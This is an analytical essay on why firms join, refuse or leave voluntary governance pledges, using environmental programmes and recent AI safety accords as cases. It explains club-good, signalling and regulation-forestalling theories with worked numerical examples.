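# Why companies join voluntary governance pledges, and why some refuse or leave

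## What a voluntary pledge is and why joining one needs explaining

A voluntary pledge is a public promise by companies to meet a standard that the law does not require. Chemical makers have promised to guard against accidents, aluminium producers to cut greenhouse gases, and AI developers to test their models before release. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

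Voluntary programmes began in Japan in the 1950s and spread around the world in the 1990s, mostly to deal with pollution, according to *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013), a review of research on environmental pledges. The largest, ISO 14001, is an international standard for managing a firm's environmental effects, and 250,000 facilities in 155 countries were participating by 2010. Pledges about AI are few and recent by comparison, so much of what researchers know about why companies join comes from studies of manufacturing and forestry.

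"Voluntary" here means only that the state does not require a firm to join. Potoski and Prakash count participation as voluntary even when customers, campaigners or officials put heavy pressure on the firm.

### Forms and sponsors

*Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Protection in the European Union* (Börkey and Lévêque, 1998), a report for the OECD, sorts pledges by how far the state takes part in them. Four forms are relevant here.

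The state is least involved when a firm sets its own policy. A company might announce that it will cut its emissions by 20 per cent over five years, and it can change the target without asking anyone. An industry code commits many firms to one text, usually through their trade association. The best known is Responsible Care, which Canada's chemical industry started in 1984 and 38 national chemical associations had adopted by 1998. Most industry codes are weaker. Börkey and Lévêque found that they typically set qualitative aims and do not provide for monitoring, reporting or sanctions.

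Companies make some pledges to governments or sign them jointly with governments. Most prominent AI pledges take this form. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including the 2023 commitments to the White House, Canada's code for generative AI, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit (frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). In European environmental agreements, the authorities usually promise in return not to legislate unless the firms miss their target. A few of these agreements are contracts that a court can enforce. In one sample, 90 per cent of the Dutch agreements were legally binding, while 97 per cent of the German ones were not. A binding agreement is still a voluntary pledge if no law required the firm to sign it.

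The fourth form is a code that helps firms comply with a statute. When Portugal adopted European pollution rules, many of its paper mills could not meet them. The rules were binding on everyone, but the government offered the mills an optional scheme with a timetable for reaching full compliance, some financial help, and a reprieve in the meantime. Mills that stayed out faced fines if inspectors caught them breaking the standards.

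A pledge's sponsor is the body that writes and runs it, which can be an NGO or a company as well as a government or a trade association. NGOs including Greenpeace and the Rainforest Alliance sponsored the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies well-managed forests, and the American paper industry responded by creating a rival programme. The Marine Stewardship Council was founded by the conservation group WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest buyers of frozen fish. A sponsor decides what members must do (the club standards) and which audits, disclosures and sanctions will hold them to it (the enforcement rules, which club theorists call "swords"). It may also allow a partial signature, which lets a firm accept only some chapters or commitments.

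### The puzzle

Joining some pledges needs no explanation, because a firm gives up nothing by promising less than it would have done anyway. In the mid-1990s, German industry promised the federal government that it would improve its energy efficiency by what worked out at 1.2 per cent a year. Börkey and Lévêque cite a calculation that efficiency had already been improving by 1.8 per cent a year since 1970.

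Others do place a burden on their members. A Canadian chemical plant under Responsible Care has to admit four assessors, two of them from outside the industry, who interview its employees, suppliers, customers and neighbours. In *Environmental Voluntary Approaches*, a set of policy briefs from a European research network, Barth, Brau and colleagues assume that profit-seeking firms will pay for extra pollution control only if they expect a net gain. Yet much of the benefit, whether cleaner air, safer products or public trust in the industry, also reaches people and firms that contributed nothing.

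Economists have names for the parts of this problem. A public good, such as a street lamp, is open to everyone, and one person's use of it leaves no less for the rest. A club good can also be shared without leaving less for others, but people can be kept out. A cinema can turn away people without tickets, though one more viewer in a half-empty hall takes nothing from the others. Free riding is enjoying a benefit without contributing to it, as a household does when its neighbours run a watch scheme that makes the street safer and it takes no part. Shirking is joining and then not doing what membership requires, such as putting the scheme's sticker in the window but skipping every patrol.

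Free riding can defeat a pledge that every firm would like to exist. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. Joining costs a firm $1 million and adds $3 million to the value of the industry's good name, which all ten share equally. A firm that joins gets back only $0.3 million of the value it adds, so joining leaves it $0.7 million worse off. If all ten join, each comes out $2 million ahead. But a firm that stays out while the other nine join does even better, because it gains $2.7 million without paying anything. Every firm can reason this way, and if they all do, none will join.

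The gap closes when a few large firms dominate. A company with 70 per cent of the industry would keep $2.1 million of the $3 million, so it would join without further inducement. Péchiney, which made over 70 per cent of France's aluminium, signed a climate agreement with the French government on its own. In less concentrated industries, sponsors worry about coverage, the share of an industry that has joined. The Dutch government refused to sign an agreement that covered less than half of its chemical industry, and 114 of 125 firms eventually joined. Some trade associations deal with free riders by making the pledge compulsory for their members.

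A firm can still join in name only and save its $1 million. Wang and colleagues point out that a company can sign a pledge that carries no penalties and then carry out only part of it, carry out none of it, or act in ways outsiders can't verify.

### Four explanations

Explaining why a firm joins therefore means accounting for the missing $0.7 million, either as a gain the firm gets by joining or as a loss it avoids.

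One possible reason companies join is the reputation that members share. Customers, investors and officials who cannot inspect every firm think better of those that carry the pledge's name. Firms outside the pledge cannot use its name, so the reputation is a club good, meaning a benefit only members receive.

Joining a pledge may also be a signal, an act that reveals a hidden quality because it costs more for those who lack it. Careful firms can meet the standards for less money than careless ones, so membership helps outsiders tell them apart.

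Forestalling is self-restraint meant to prevent or weaken a future law. Legislators and voters have less reason to demand a law if they believe an industry is handling its own problems, and firms may prefer a promise they helped write over a law.

Some firms join a pledge because they expect a law to be passed whatever they do. They want to learn early how to comply, or they hope legislators will adopt the pledge's text, and with it the firms' existing practice, as the legal standard.

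Some of these gains explain joining better than others. A pledge that prevents a law prevents it for the whole industry, including non-members, so a firm can leave the pledging to others unless it is big enough for its signature to affect whether the law passes. Preventing a law is not always bad for the public. Barth and colleagues distinguish a pledge that wins firms a lower target, at the public's expense, from one that keeps the target and lets firms choose a cheaper way to reach it.

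Much of the literature calls forestalling "preemption", which can be confusing because in American law federal preemption means a national law overriding state laws. Potoski and Prakash have used the word in both senses. They describe a "preemption perspective" on which firms use pledges to avoid regulation, and in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* they write of the federal environmental agency preempting the policies of states that fall below its minimum standards. Both meanings also appear in AI policy. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the September 2026 accord as a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, and also mentions attempts in Congress to preempt state AI rules. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists overriding state AI laws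 among the White House's proposals of March 2026. Forestalling succeeds when no law passes, or only a mild one, while federal preemption needs Congress or a federal agency to act, but a company can want both without contradiction.

### Why motive is hard to read

One signature can fit all four explanations, as the September accord illustrates. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the White House that "safety is how trust is earned", which sounds like the reputation explanation. The companies were already taking some of the steps, as one would expect of careful firms sending a signal, but also of firms that wanted a pledge that required no change. The president who signed alongside them opposes federal legislation, which fits forestalling, yet the text allows that its steps might later become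 law. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg gave support to two readings when he called the accord "a start" and spoke of the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Asking firms why they joined does not help much, because they would speak of trust and safety under any of the four explanations. A company that joined to head off a law can hardly say so without undermining the effort, and one that joined for its reputation will prefer to talk about responsibility.

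Motives can also overlap. After a series of major accidents in the early 1980s, Canada's chemical companies feared that public anger would lead to new national legislation or tight local limits on their plants. They created Responsible Care with the declared aim of improving the industry's reputation, but they probably also wanted to forestall regulation, since a better reputation would help prevent it. Motives can change too. Potoski and Prakash note that a programme that began as a way to avoid regulation may become a serious one, and they conclude that it should be judged by whether it changes conduct, whatever its founders wanted.

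Motive matters for predicting what members will do next, even if it is reasonable to ignore it when judging a programme. A firm that joined to forestall a law has little reason to stay once the threat has gone. A firm that joined to protect its reputation should stay for as long as customers or investors care, and one that was preparing for a statute may lose interest if the bill dies. Refusals and departures are therefore informative about firms' motives, often more so than signing.

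### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory, including mathematical models, can show under what conditions a motive would be strong enough to make a firm join. It can rule out an explanation when those conditions are absent. For example, joining a pledge cannot signal that a firm is careful if joining is just as burdensome for careless firms. But theory cannot show which of the remaining motives led a firm to join.

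Statistical studies compare firms that joined with firms that did not. Prakash and Potoski did this for ISO 14001, using adoption rates across countries, data on individual American facilities, and interviews with managers and regulators. These studies can show what sort of firm joins, under what pressure, and whether any gain follows. But firms choose whether to join, so those that joined may already have differed from the rest, and a gain that follows joining may not be the reason the firm joined.

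Experiments avoid the problem of self-selection. Researchers can tell a randomly chosen half of their respondents about a pledge and then ask everyone how much regulation they want. If support for regulation is lower among those told about the pledge, then a pledge can reduce public demand for regulation. This would not show whether any company signed in order to forestall regulation.

Case studies show the order of events and sometimes offer a useful comparison. French chemical firms adopted Responsible Care in 1990, with no recent major accident and no threat of new law. Their version only recommended the codes of practice that Canadian firms had to follow, and it relied on self-reporting, whereas Canada later used outside assessors. Börkey and Lévêque infer that pressure from the authorities and the public gives a pledge its force. This is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate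 the effect of fearing legislation from the effect of fearing a bad reputation, because the Canadian firms feared both.

Company documents record what a firm promised on a given date and what it revised when circumstances changed. Firms write most of these documents for outsiders, so the timing of a revision usually deserves more weight than the reason the firm gives. Even with a full record of conduct, the public cannot know what companies would have done without signing, a problem Wang and colleagues identify in the 2023 White House commitments.

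Bills, amendments and final texts can show that a law stalled after a pledge or borrowed the pledge's wording, but they are better evidence of consequences than of intentions. The companies that signed in 2023 said they meant to keep their commitments until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) states that the president's executive order on AI built on those commitments. This is consistent with companies signing to prepare for law. But the government drew the connection to the order afterwards, and the companies may have signed with no such order in mind.

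## Theory: a pledge as a shared reputation and as a signal

Two of the four explanations for joining concern a firm's reputation. In the club account, members share a reputation, while in the signalling account, signing distinguishes careful firms from others. Real pledges often mix the two, but the accounts lead to different predictions about which firms will sign and which will leave.

### From swimming pools to pledges

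Buchanan (1965), in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*, asked how many people should share a good. He was interested in the wide range of goods between a pair of shoes, which suits one owner, and a purely public good, which suits a group of any size. His main example is a swimming pool. A family that would never pay for a whole pool may pay for a share of one. Each family that joins lowers the dues but makes the water more crowded, and the club has reached its best size when the saving from one more family no longer makes up for the crowding. If the pool costs $12,000 a year and 20 families share it, each pays $600. A twenty-first family would save each of the others about $29, so they should admit it only if each would pay less than that to avoid the extra crowding.

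A larger pool costs more but comfortably holds more people, so a club should choose its pool and its number of members together. Buchanan solved for both at once, according to Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023). For a pledge, the equivalent choices are the number of members and the strictness of the standards. Buchanan limited his theory to people who join because of the costs and benefits, so it does not cover those who join to be with the other members. A chief executive who signs because all their peers are signing may be closer to the second group.

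Potoski and Prakash applied the theory to pledges. Where a swimming club's members pay dues to use a pool, a pledge's members may pay a small fee but mostly contribute by doing the work that the standards require, such as cutting emissions. In return, they share the pledge's good reputation. The public also gets cleaner air, and Buchanan's clubs have no such public benefit.

Some customers, lenders and officials would treat a careful firm better if they could recognise one, and some firms would take more care if they expected better treatment in return. But outsiders cannot see how a firm runs its plants, so they don't offer better treatment and the firms don't take more care. A pledge with a known name and known rules makes this exchange possible.

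A firm could seek the same reward with its own promise, but outsiders have reason to doubt a promise that the firm can drop as soon as it becomes inconvenient, whereas no single member can rewrite a pledge's rules. A shared name is also cheaper to establish, because customers need to learn about one programme instead of fifty company policies, and the members can split the cost of telling them. The argument is weaker for a pledge that leaves each signatory to write its own policy, because a firm can then revise the part that matters without asking the others.

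### Strictness against numbers

A stricter pledge earns each member more respect, but fewer firms can meet its requirements. The pledge's name also becomes more valuable as more firms join, because each new member makes it more familiar. Potoski and Prakash compare this to a language, which becomes more useful to each speaker as more people learn it. But if every firm in an industry belongs, the name no longer helps anyone pick out the better firms.

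Suppose an industry has ten firms. Meeting the pledge's standard costs the first firm 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10. If *n* firms belong, each gains *n*(12 − *n*)/6 from the shared name. This gain rises until there are six members, as the name becomes better known, then falls as the name becomes less distinctive. The firms with the lowest costs gain the most after costs, so they join first. The sixth firm pays 6 and gains 6, which is just enough for it to join. The seventh would pay 7 and gain 5.83, so it stays out.

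Now suppose the sponsor doubles what it requires. Every firm's cost doubles, and the gain rises by half because outsiders think more highly of the members. The fourth firm pays 8 and gains 8, while the fifth would pay 10 and gain 8.75. Membership therefore falls from six firms to four, but total work rises from 6 units to 8 because each member now does two units instead of one.

Under the original standard, if outsiders doubt that members comply and this halves the gain from membership, six members would gain 3 each, so the firms with costs of 4, 5 and 6 would leave. The remaining three would gain 2.25 each, so the firm with a cost of 3 would leave. The last two would then gain 1.67 each, so the firm with a cost of 2 would leave as well. The first firm would gain only 0.92 on its own, which is less than its cost of 1, so no firm that intends to comply would join.

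| Members | Cost to the last firm to join | Gain per member | Cost to the last firm, doubled standard | Gain, doubled standard | Gain, original standard, if outsiders doubt compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.83 | 2 | 2.75 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.33 | 4 | 5.00 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.50 | 6 | 6.75 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.33 | 8 | 8.00 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.83 | 10 | 8.75 | 2.92 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 12 | 9.00 | 3.00 |
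| 7 | 7 | 5.83 | 14 | 8.75 | 2.92 |

The stricter pledge does better only because the reward rose with the standard. If the gain had stayed the same, doubling the costs would have left the pledge with no members, so a sponsor that tightens its standards is counting on outsiders to notice. Forcing the remaining firms to join the original pledge would not help its members. If all ten firms joined, each would gain 3.33, which covers the costs of only the first three.

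Some sponsors avoid the choice by offering several standards. LEED, a certification scheme for buildings, has four levels from Certified to Platinum, so a developer can pick the highest level at which the added recognition is still worth the added cost.

The example assumes that outsiders reward members, but Potoski and Prakash give reasons why they may not. A shopper who pays more for a cleaner product breathes the same air as one who buys the cheaper brand, so customers are tempted to free ride too. Pledges do better when the customer also benefits personally. For example, appliances with the US government's Energy Star label use less electricity, which lowers the buyer's bills.

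Outsiders may also treat membership as a minimum. Investors might give a chemical company no credit for joining a pledge that its competitors have joined, yet value it less if it stays out. In theory, avoiding a loss is worth as much as an equal gain, but managers find it harder to justify spending money to avoid a loss.

### Enforcement rules and the sponsor's own promises

In the example, doubt alone was enough to leave the pledge with no members, which is why club theorists focus so much on audits, disclosure and sanctions. These measures cost money, and a sponsor can use them too much or too little.

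Club theory treats shirking as a choice that firms make when they benefit from it. Potoski and Prakash also describe a sociological view, in which members hold one another to the rules through shared professional norms. Lenox (2003) doubts that such informal pressure is enough, based on research into the American chemical industry in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*. Other firms shirk because they do not know how to comply. This is most likely among small suppliers that joined because a customer insisted, and training would help them more than the threat of expulsion.

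Outsiders and members also have to trust the sponsor to maintain the standards. Once a pledge has a good reputation, its sponsor can quietly weaken the standards and still benefit for some time, because reputations change slowly. Outsiders are especially wary of this when a trade association runs the pledge.

Firms have the opposite fear, that the sponsor will tighten the standard after they join. A company that has bought equipment and trained staff to meet the standard would lose much of that investment by leaving, and it might also face a hostile campaign, so the sponsor could take advantage of it. A firm that expects this may never join. Potoski and Prakash think firms will worry about it most when the sponsor is an NGO.

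A sponsor can ease both fears by making its rules hard to change. The International Organization for Standardization, which runs ISO 14001, adopts or changes a standard only if two-thirds of the members that took part in developing it and three-quarters of all voting members approve. The American paper industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative has an external review board of 18 independent experts. A sponsor can also submit its pledge to an outside body such as the ISEAL Alliance, an organisation of standard setters with a code on how to write standards. In each case the sponsor gives up some flexibility, which it will need if the technology changes faster than its members can agree.

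### Crowding, free riding and the choice of sponsor

In *Green Clubs* (2010), van 't Veld and Kotchen built a mathematical model of Potoski and Prakash's verbal account and used it to compare governments, environmental groups and trade associations as sponsors.

All firms in the model are alike, and each sells one unit of a product. A firm can make the product greener, to a level θ, at an extra cost of αθ. Customers who trust the pledge's label will pay a premium of up to *f*(θ) for the greener version, although each further improvement adds less to the premium than the one before. Without a label they could not check a firm's claim, so no firm would bother. Running the club costs each member *c*(*n*), where *n* is the number of members. This cost falls at first, as more firms share the fixed expenses, and later rises, because a large programme is harder to negotiate and monitor. A label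 that lost its cachet as it spread would have the same effect. A member's profit from belonging is therefore

*f*(θ) − αθ − *c*(*n*).

If the club is open to all, firms keep joining until this profit falls to zero, so open membership eliminates the private gain.

An open club can be too big or too small. It can be too big because a firm that joins a club already past its cheapest size raises the other members' running costs and has no reason to care. This is Buchanan's crowding. It can be too small because of free riding, since a customer deciding whether to pay the premium ignores the benefit to everyone else. Crowding is the greater problem when the public benefit is small and free riding is the greater problem when it is large, so at one value in between the two cancel out and the open club is the right size.

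A government sponsor wants to maximise everyone's welfare. It could correct both errors with a charge or subsidy on membership. But governments often turn to voluntary programmes because they lack the political support for a mandatory one, and they may lack support for a tax too. They also cannot turn away a firm that meets the standard. That leaves only the standard to choose. Since open membership leaves no private gain to protect, the government does best to pick the standard that yields the greatest total improvement, *n*θ. An environmental group also aims to maximise total improvement, so the two sponsors choose the same pledge.

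A trade association wants the highest profit per member. It would raise the standard only until further improvement added as much to costs as to the premium, and it would stop admitting members once *c*(*n*) reached its lowest point. The result is a smaller club with a weaker standard, chosen without regard to the public benefit. Competition law may forbid firms to exclude rivals in this way. If an industry club has to admit everyone, it earns its members nothing, so the industry would have no reason to start one.

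Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that a government might reasonably let industry run a pledge, and even relax competition law for it, when the public benefit is small. The members' profits then outweigh what the public loses from a weaker standard. When the public benefit is large, the government does better to run the pledge itself or let an NGO run it.

The members' profits also help keep them honest. Suppose checks catch a cheating member with probability *q* each year, and the club expels it for good. Expulsion may be the only punishment that a voluntary programme has, because a member facing anything worse can resign. Van 't Veld and Kotchen take this point from Lenox and Nash, who compared four trade-association programmes in 2003. A firm will comply if the chance of detection times the value of its future membership is at least as great as the chance of escaping detection times the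 cost it saves by cheating. This means that the yearly profit from membership must be at least

(1 − δ)(1 − *q*)/*q*

times the cost of compliance, where δ is the value today of a dollar next year. If checks catch one cheat in five and firms discount the future at 10 per cent a year, membership has to bring a yearly profit of about 36 per cent of the compliance cost. If checks catch half of the cheats, about 9 per cent is enough.

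Open membership threatens compliance, since new members drive the profit from membership towards zero and firms with nothing to lose will cheat. If customers don't hear about expulsions, firms will keep joining in order to cheat, customers will expect this, and the pledge can survive only if monitoring is perfect or membership is closed to new firms. If customers do hear about expulsions, a firm thinking of joining can foresee that one member too many would lead to cheating, expulsions and a collapse in sales, so it stays out. In that case, a sponsor could deliberately monitor laxly to keep the membership small and profitable.

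That last result depends on everyone having a great deal of foresight, and real sponsors probably have simpler reasons for lax monitoring. Van 't Veld and Kotchen also draw a more practical implication, that government and industry sponsors can benefit from publicising their enforcement. The model leaves out differences between firms, competition between pledges and the wish to avoid regulation, so it can't be used to compare the importance of reputation with that of other motives for joining.

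### The reputation an industry shares anyway

Outsiders judge whole industries as well as pledges, so a company shares its industry's reputation whether or not it signs a pledge. King, Lenox and Barnett called this shared reputation a "reputation commons" in *Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem* (2002). A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage.

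*Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) explains how firms in an industry come to share a reputation. Outsiders often cannot tell one firm's conduct from another's, so an accident at one changes what they believe about the rest. They may also punish a whole industry. The American government, for example, charged all chemical producers for cleaning up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which had contributed to the waste. Activists sometimes target a single firm, but if they choose it arbitrarily, every firm is at risk of being targeted. Nike faced protests over working conditions at its suppliers, even though conditions were no worse there than at its rivals' suppliers.

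Executives have described the problem in similar terms. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, an executive at another oil company, Amoco, said the company would "have to live with the sins of our brothers". In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A vice president of Dow Chemical recalled learning that "if another company had an accident, all of us would be hurt".

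Because nobody can exclude a firm from its industry's reputation, the free-riding problem of the ten equal firms applies fully here. Large or highly profitable firms have the most to lose from a rival's accident, so Potoski and Prakash expect them to take the lead. Lenox also cites a model by Segerson and Dawson in which some firms pay while others free ride. The firms that pay do so because they fear the effort would otherwise fail, which would cost them more than membership.

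A shared reputation gives members a reason to care who else joins. Fauchart and Cowan (2014), in *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, studied collective action by Europe's chlorine producers and argued that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good. The worst contributor determines the quality of such a good, just as the lowest stretch of a dyke determines how well it protects a town. If they are right, a careful company gains much more from improving its most careless rival's plants than from further improving its own. It would want that rival in the pledge, and it might welcome a rule making membership compulsory.

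Making a code compulsory is risky for a trade association, because a firm that resents the rules can leave and still benefit from much of the association's lobbying. Jennifer Nash, a researcher on industry codes, observes that associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and governments consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Pressure on rivals can also be self-interested. Small firms are often wary of an industry pledge because its obligations would cost them more than they would cost large firms, which could suit a large firm.

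A pledge can protect an industry's reputation without making anyone safer. Barnett and King point out that members can pool money for advertising and lobbying, or reassure the public quickly after an accident. Members can also explain the risks to neighbours in advance, so that neighbours learn less about them from an accident.

These methods protect the whole industry, whereas a pledge that works as a signal shifts blame from its members to non-members. Barnett and King derive a prediction from each purpose. If a pledge reassures the public about its members, an accident at a member firm should do less harm to the rest of the industry. If it works as a signal, an accident at another firm should harm members less than non-members. Firms that want to protect the industry's reputation need their careless rivals to join, while firms that want to stand out need those rivals to stay out.

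### Signalling

Signaling theory comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be but can see how much education the applicant has. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2, and education does not change this. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, counting effort as well as money, and the more productive ones half as much.

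Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would have 0.5 left after the cost of education, so they take the wage of 1 instead. A more productive applicant would have 1.25 left, so they study. The employer finds that educated workers are more productive and keeps paying them more. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect.

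The signal works only because education costs the two groups different amounts. Education adds nothing to output in Spence's example, so a signal can work without doing any good in itself. A pledge could likewise separate careful firms from careless ones through paperwork that only well-run companies find easy, without making anything safer. A stricter requirement also does not always sort people better. Requiring 1.9 units of education separates the applicants no more accurately than requiring 1.1, and it costs the productive ones more.

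Barnett and King list what a pledge needs to work this way. Joining must be too costly for inferior firms, but the reward must cover the cost for good ones. Someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish firms individually, such as by choosing whose products to buy. Barnett and King cite Terlaak and King (2006) for the idea that such an institution could direct sanctions away from its members.

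Suppose a reputation for care is worth $5 million to a firm. Complying with a pledge costs a careful firm $3 million, because it already does much of the work, and costs a careless firm $7 million. A careful firm would gain $2 million by signing and a careless firm would lose $2 million, so only careful firms sign, and outsiders are right to trust the signature. If the reputation were worth more than $7 million, careless firms would want to sign and comply too. Outsiders could no longer tell from a signature which firms had been careful to begin with, though the public might be safer.

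### When careless firms can sign too

Now suppose a careless firm can sign without complying, at a cost of 0.5 for paperwork and publicity, and every firm signs. If 40 per cent of the firms are careful and outsiders cannot tell which, a signature is worth 40 per cent of 5, or 2. A careless firm gains 1.5. A careful firm pays 3 for a reward of 2, so it quits. Once outsiders realise that only careless firms remain, the signature becomes worthless, and those firms have no reason to keep paying for it. The careful firms would have stayed if they had made up at least 60 per cent of the industry.

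Lenox argues that membership works partly as insurance. A firm sued after an accident can point to the pledge as evidence that it followed accepted practice, so the firms most likely to need that defence have the most reason to join. Economists call this adverse selection, and Lenox expects it wherever a programme does not screen its members. Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a firm takes less care once it is protected.

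He divides firms into leaders, which join and comply; laggards, which join and shirk; loners, which take care without joining; and free riders, which do neither. Early Responsible Care was vulnerable to laggards because it had no effective outside inspection and no way to penalize members that broke its rules, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

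Enforcement can restore the signal. Suppose a firm caught shirking pays a penalty of 10. A careless firm that signs without complying gains 5, spends 0.5 and risks the penalty, so shirking becomes unprofitable once checks catch more than 45 per cent of shirkers. Careful firms might also be tempted to shirk, but they earn 2 by complying, so checks that catch more than 25 per cent are enough to deter them.

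It is less clear who could impose a penalty of 10. Lenox notes that fines by a trade association are likely to raise concerns under competition law, and that a firm can leave instead of paying. If expulsion is the only sanction, and a firm caught shirking loses only the reward of 5, checks have to catch over 90 per cent of shirkers. They can catch fewer if an expelled firm also loses its rewards in later years, as in Van 't Veld and Kotchen's model. The state can also help, as America's Federal Trade Commission has done since 1992 by issuing guidelines for firms' environmental claims, which should make a false claim riskier.

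Potoski and Prakash apply the word "greenwash" to programmes that create an impression of care while imposing no real obligations. Lyon and Maxwell, in *Greenwash* (2011), apply it to a firm that publicises its good environmental results and keeps quiet about the bad ones. In their model, firms with middling records are the most likely to greenwash. An activist group may audit a firm and punish it for what it left out, but this threat does not always make firms more open, because they can avoid the charge of telling half the truth by publishing nothing. Similarly, if critics attack a pledge's members for every shortfall and ignore firms that never signed, a fairly careful company may decide that joining is not worth the exposure.

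### What each account predicts

If firms join to gain the pledge's good reputation, the members should be those that can comply cheaply or whose customers care most, and a demanding pledge should stop gaining members before the whole industry has joined. If firms join to protect the reputation that all firms in the industry share, whether or not they sign, the largest should sign first and then press others to follow, especially those most likely to cause an accident.

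If a signature is a signal, careful firms should sign, particularly ones that outsiders know little about. Potoski and Prakash note that joining is worth more to a firm with few other ways to prove itself, such as an exporter in a country where firms often break environmental law. By the same reasoning, a company that already has the public's trust could lose little by refusing to sign, so a refusal is weak evidence of carelessness.

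Whether firms sign only part of a pledge depends on how closely outsiders check what they signed. Say the pledge in the signalling example has two chapters. The first costs every firm 1, and the second costs careful firms 2 and careless firms 6. Signing only the first reveals nothing about a firm, because it costs every firm the same. If the public hears only that a company has "signed", even careful firms will stop at the first chapter, for a net gain of 4 rather than 2. If outsiders give credit only for both chapters, careful firms will sign both, and a missing second chapter suggests that the firm would find it expensive.

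Under the club account, signing only part of a pledge is less of a problem, because it is like earning a lower tier of LEED certification, with less work for less credit. Leading firms trying to protect an industry's reputation may even encourage it. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association that runs Responsible Care in the United States, has admitted outside firms as affiliates without requiring them to adopt all of its standards.

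Departures can help show which account fits. If a sponsor tightens the standards and the reward for membership does not rise enough to match, the firms with the highest compliance costs should leave first. If many members shirk and outsiders notice, firms that comply should leave while the shirkers stay, at least until the pledge's name is worthless. A company that joined to protect its industry's reputation should stay even if the pledge does nothing for its own image, as long as enough large rivals stay too. It might leave once the public can tell it apart from them. Timing also matters, because a firm that expects a sanction can avoid it by leaving.

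## Theory: a pledge as a way to hold off regulation

Companies rarely admit that they are restraining themselves to avoid a law, but Herbert Phillips, technical director of America's home appliance association, once did: "The only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government." Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, quote him and cite a 1995 newspaper report that six large Wall Street firms had tightened their controls on derivatives sales to prevent legal restrictions.

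The usual explanation for how a pledge holds off regulation is that laws need people to campaign for them, and campaigning is expensive. If an industry does enough on its own, those people may decide that a campaign isn't worth the expense. The legislature can still pass a law, whatever the industry has promised.

### How restraint deters a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) turned this idea into a model in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, which they published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000. The model is about pollution, but they expected its logic to apply to other kinds of self-restraint.

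Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Citizens see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise. Organising has a fixed cost, because citizens have to learn how the pollution affects them, find others who care and agree on what to demand. If they organise, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the balance of spending determines how much more pollution the law requires firms to cut. Firms then produce and sell under whatever rules apply.

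Citizens therefore choose between accepting what the firms have already done and spending resources on a campaign for more. Each extra unit of voluntary abatement adds its full value to the first option but less to the second, because a campaign would probably have won some of that abatement anyway. If firms abate enough, citizens do at least as well by not campaigning. This theory of deterrence is unusual because the industry makes not campaigning more rewarding. A company normally keeps a rival out of its market by making entry less rewarding.

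To hold off regulation, the restraint has to be hard to reverse. If firms could drop it as soon as citizens lost interest, citizens would expect this and organise anyway. Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms build the abatement into their production technology or bind themselves in some other way. Many pledges are much easier to abandon, so they should deter regulation less than the model implies.

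### A worked example

Suppose citizens value *a* units of abatement at 2*a* − 0.1*a*². Each additional unit is worth less to them than the one before, and the total value peaks at 10 when abatement reaches ten units. A law would require all ten. Each unit costs the industry 1, and organising costs citizens 4. Suppose also, for now, that citizens who organise are sure to win.

A campaign would leave citizens with a net benefit of 10 − 4 = 6. They won't campaign if voluntary abatement is worth at least 6 to them, so the industry needs to offer the amount *a* that satisfies 2*a* − 0.1*a*² = 6, which is about 3.7 units. More generally, if organising costs *F*, the industry has to offer 10 − √(10*F*) units.

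The industry pays 3.7 under the pledge instead of 10 under the law, a saving of 6.3. Citizens get 6 whether they accept the pledge or fight for the law, so the industry keeps the whole gain from avoiding the campaign. The pledge needs little more than a third of the abatement that the law would have required, because those first units provide 60 per cent of the benefit.

If organising costs only 1, a campaign would be worth 9 to citizens, and firms must offer about 6.8 units to prevent it. If organising costs 10 or more, citizens would never organise and firms offer nothing. A lower organising cost therefore helps citizens even if they never organise, because firms must offer more to prevent a campaign.

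The pledge also produces higher total welfare than the law, counting both the citizens' benefits and the industry's costs. If organising costs 4, the pledge yields 6 − 3.7 = 2.3, while the law yields 10 − 10 − 4 = −4. But this result depends heavily on how strict the law is. Five units of abatement would maximise total welfare, and the law requires ten because it ignores the industry's costs. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, laws tend to be too weak instead, because citizens far outnumber firms and each citizen is therefore more tempted to leave the lobbying to others.

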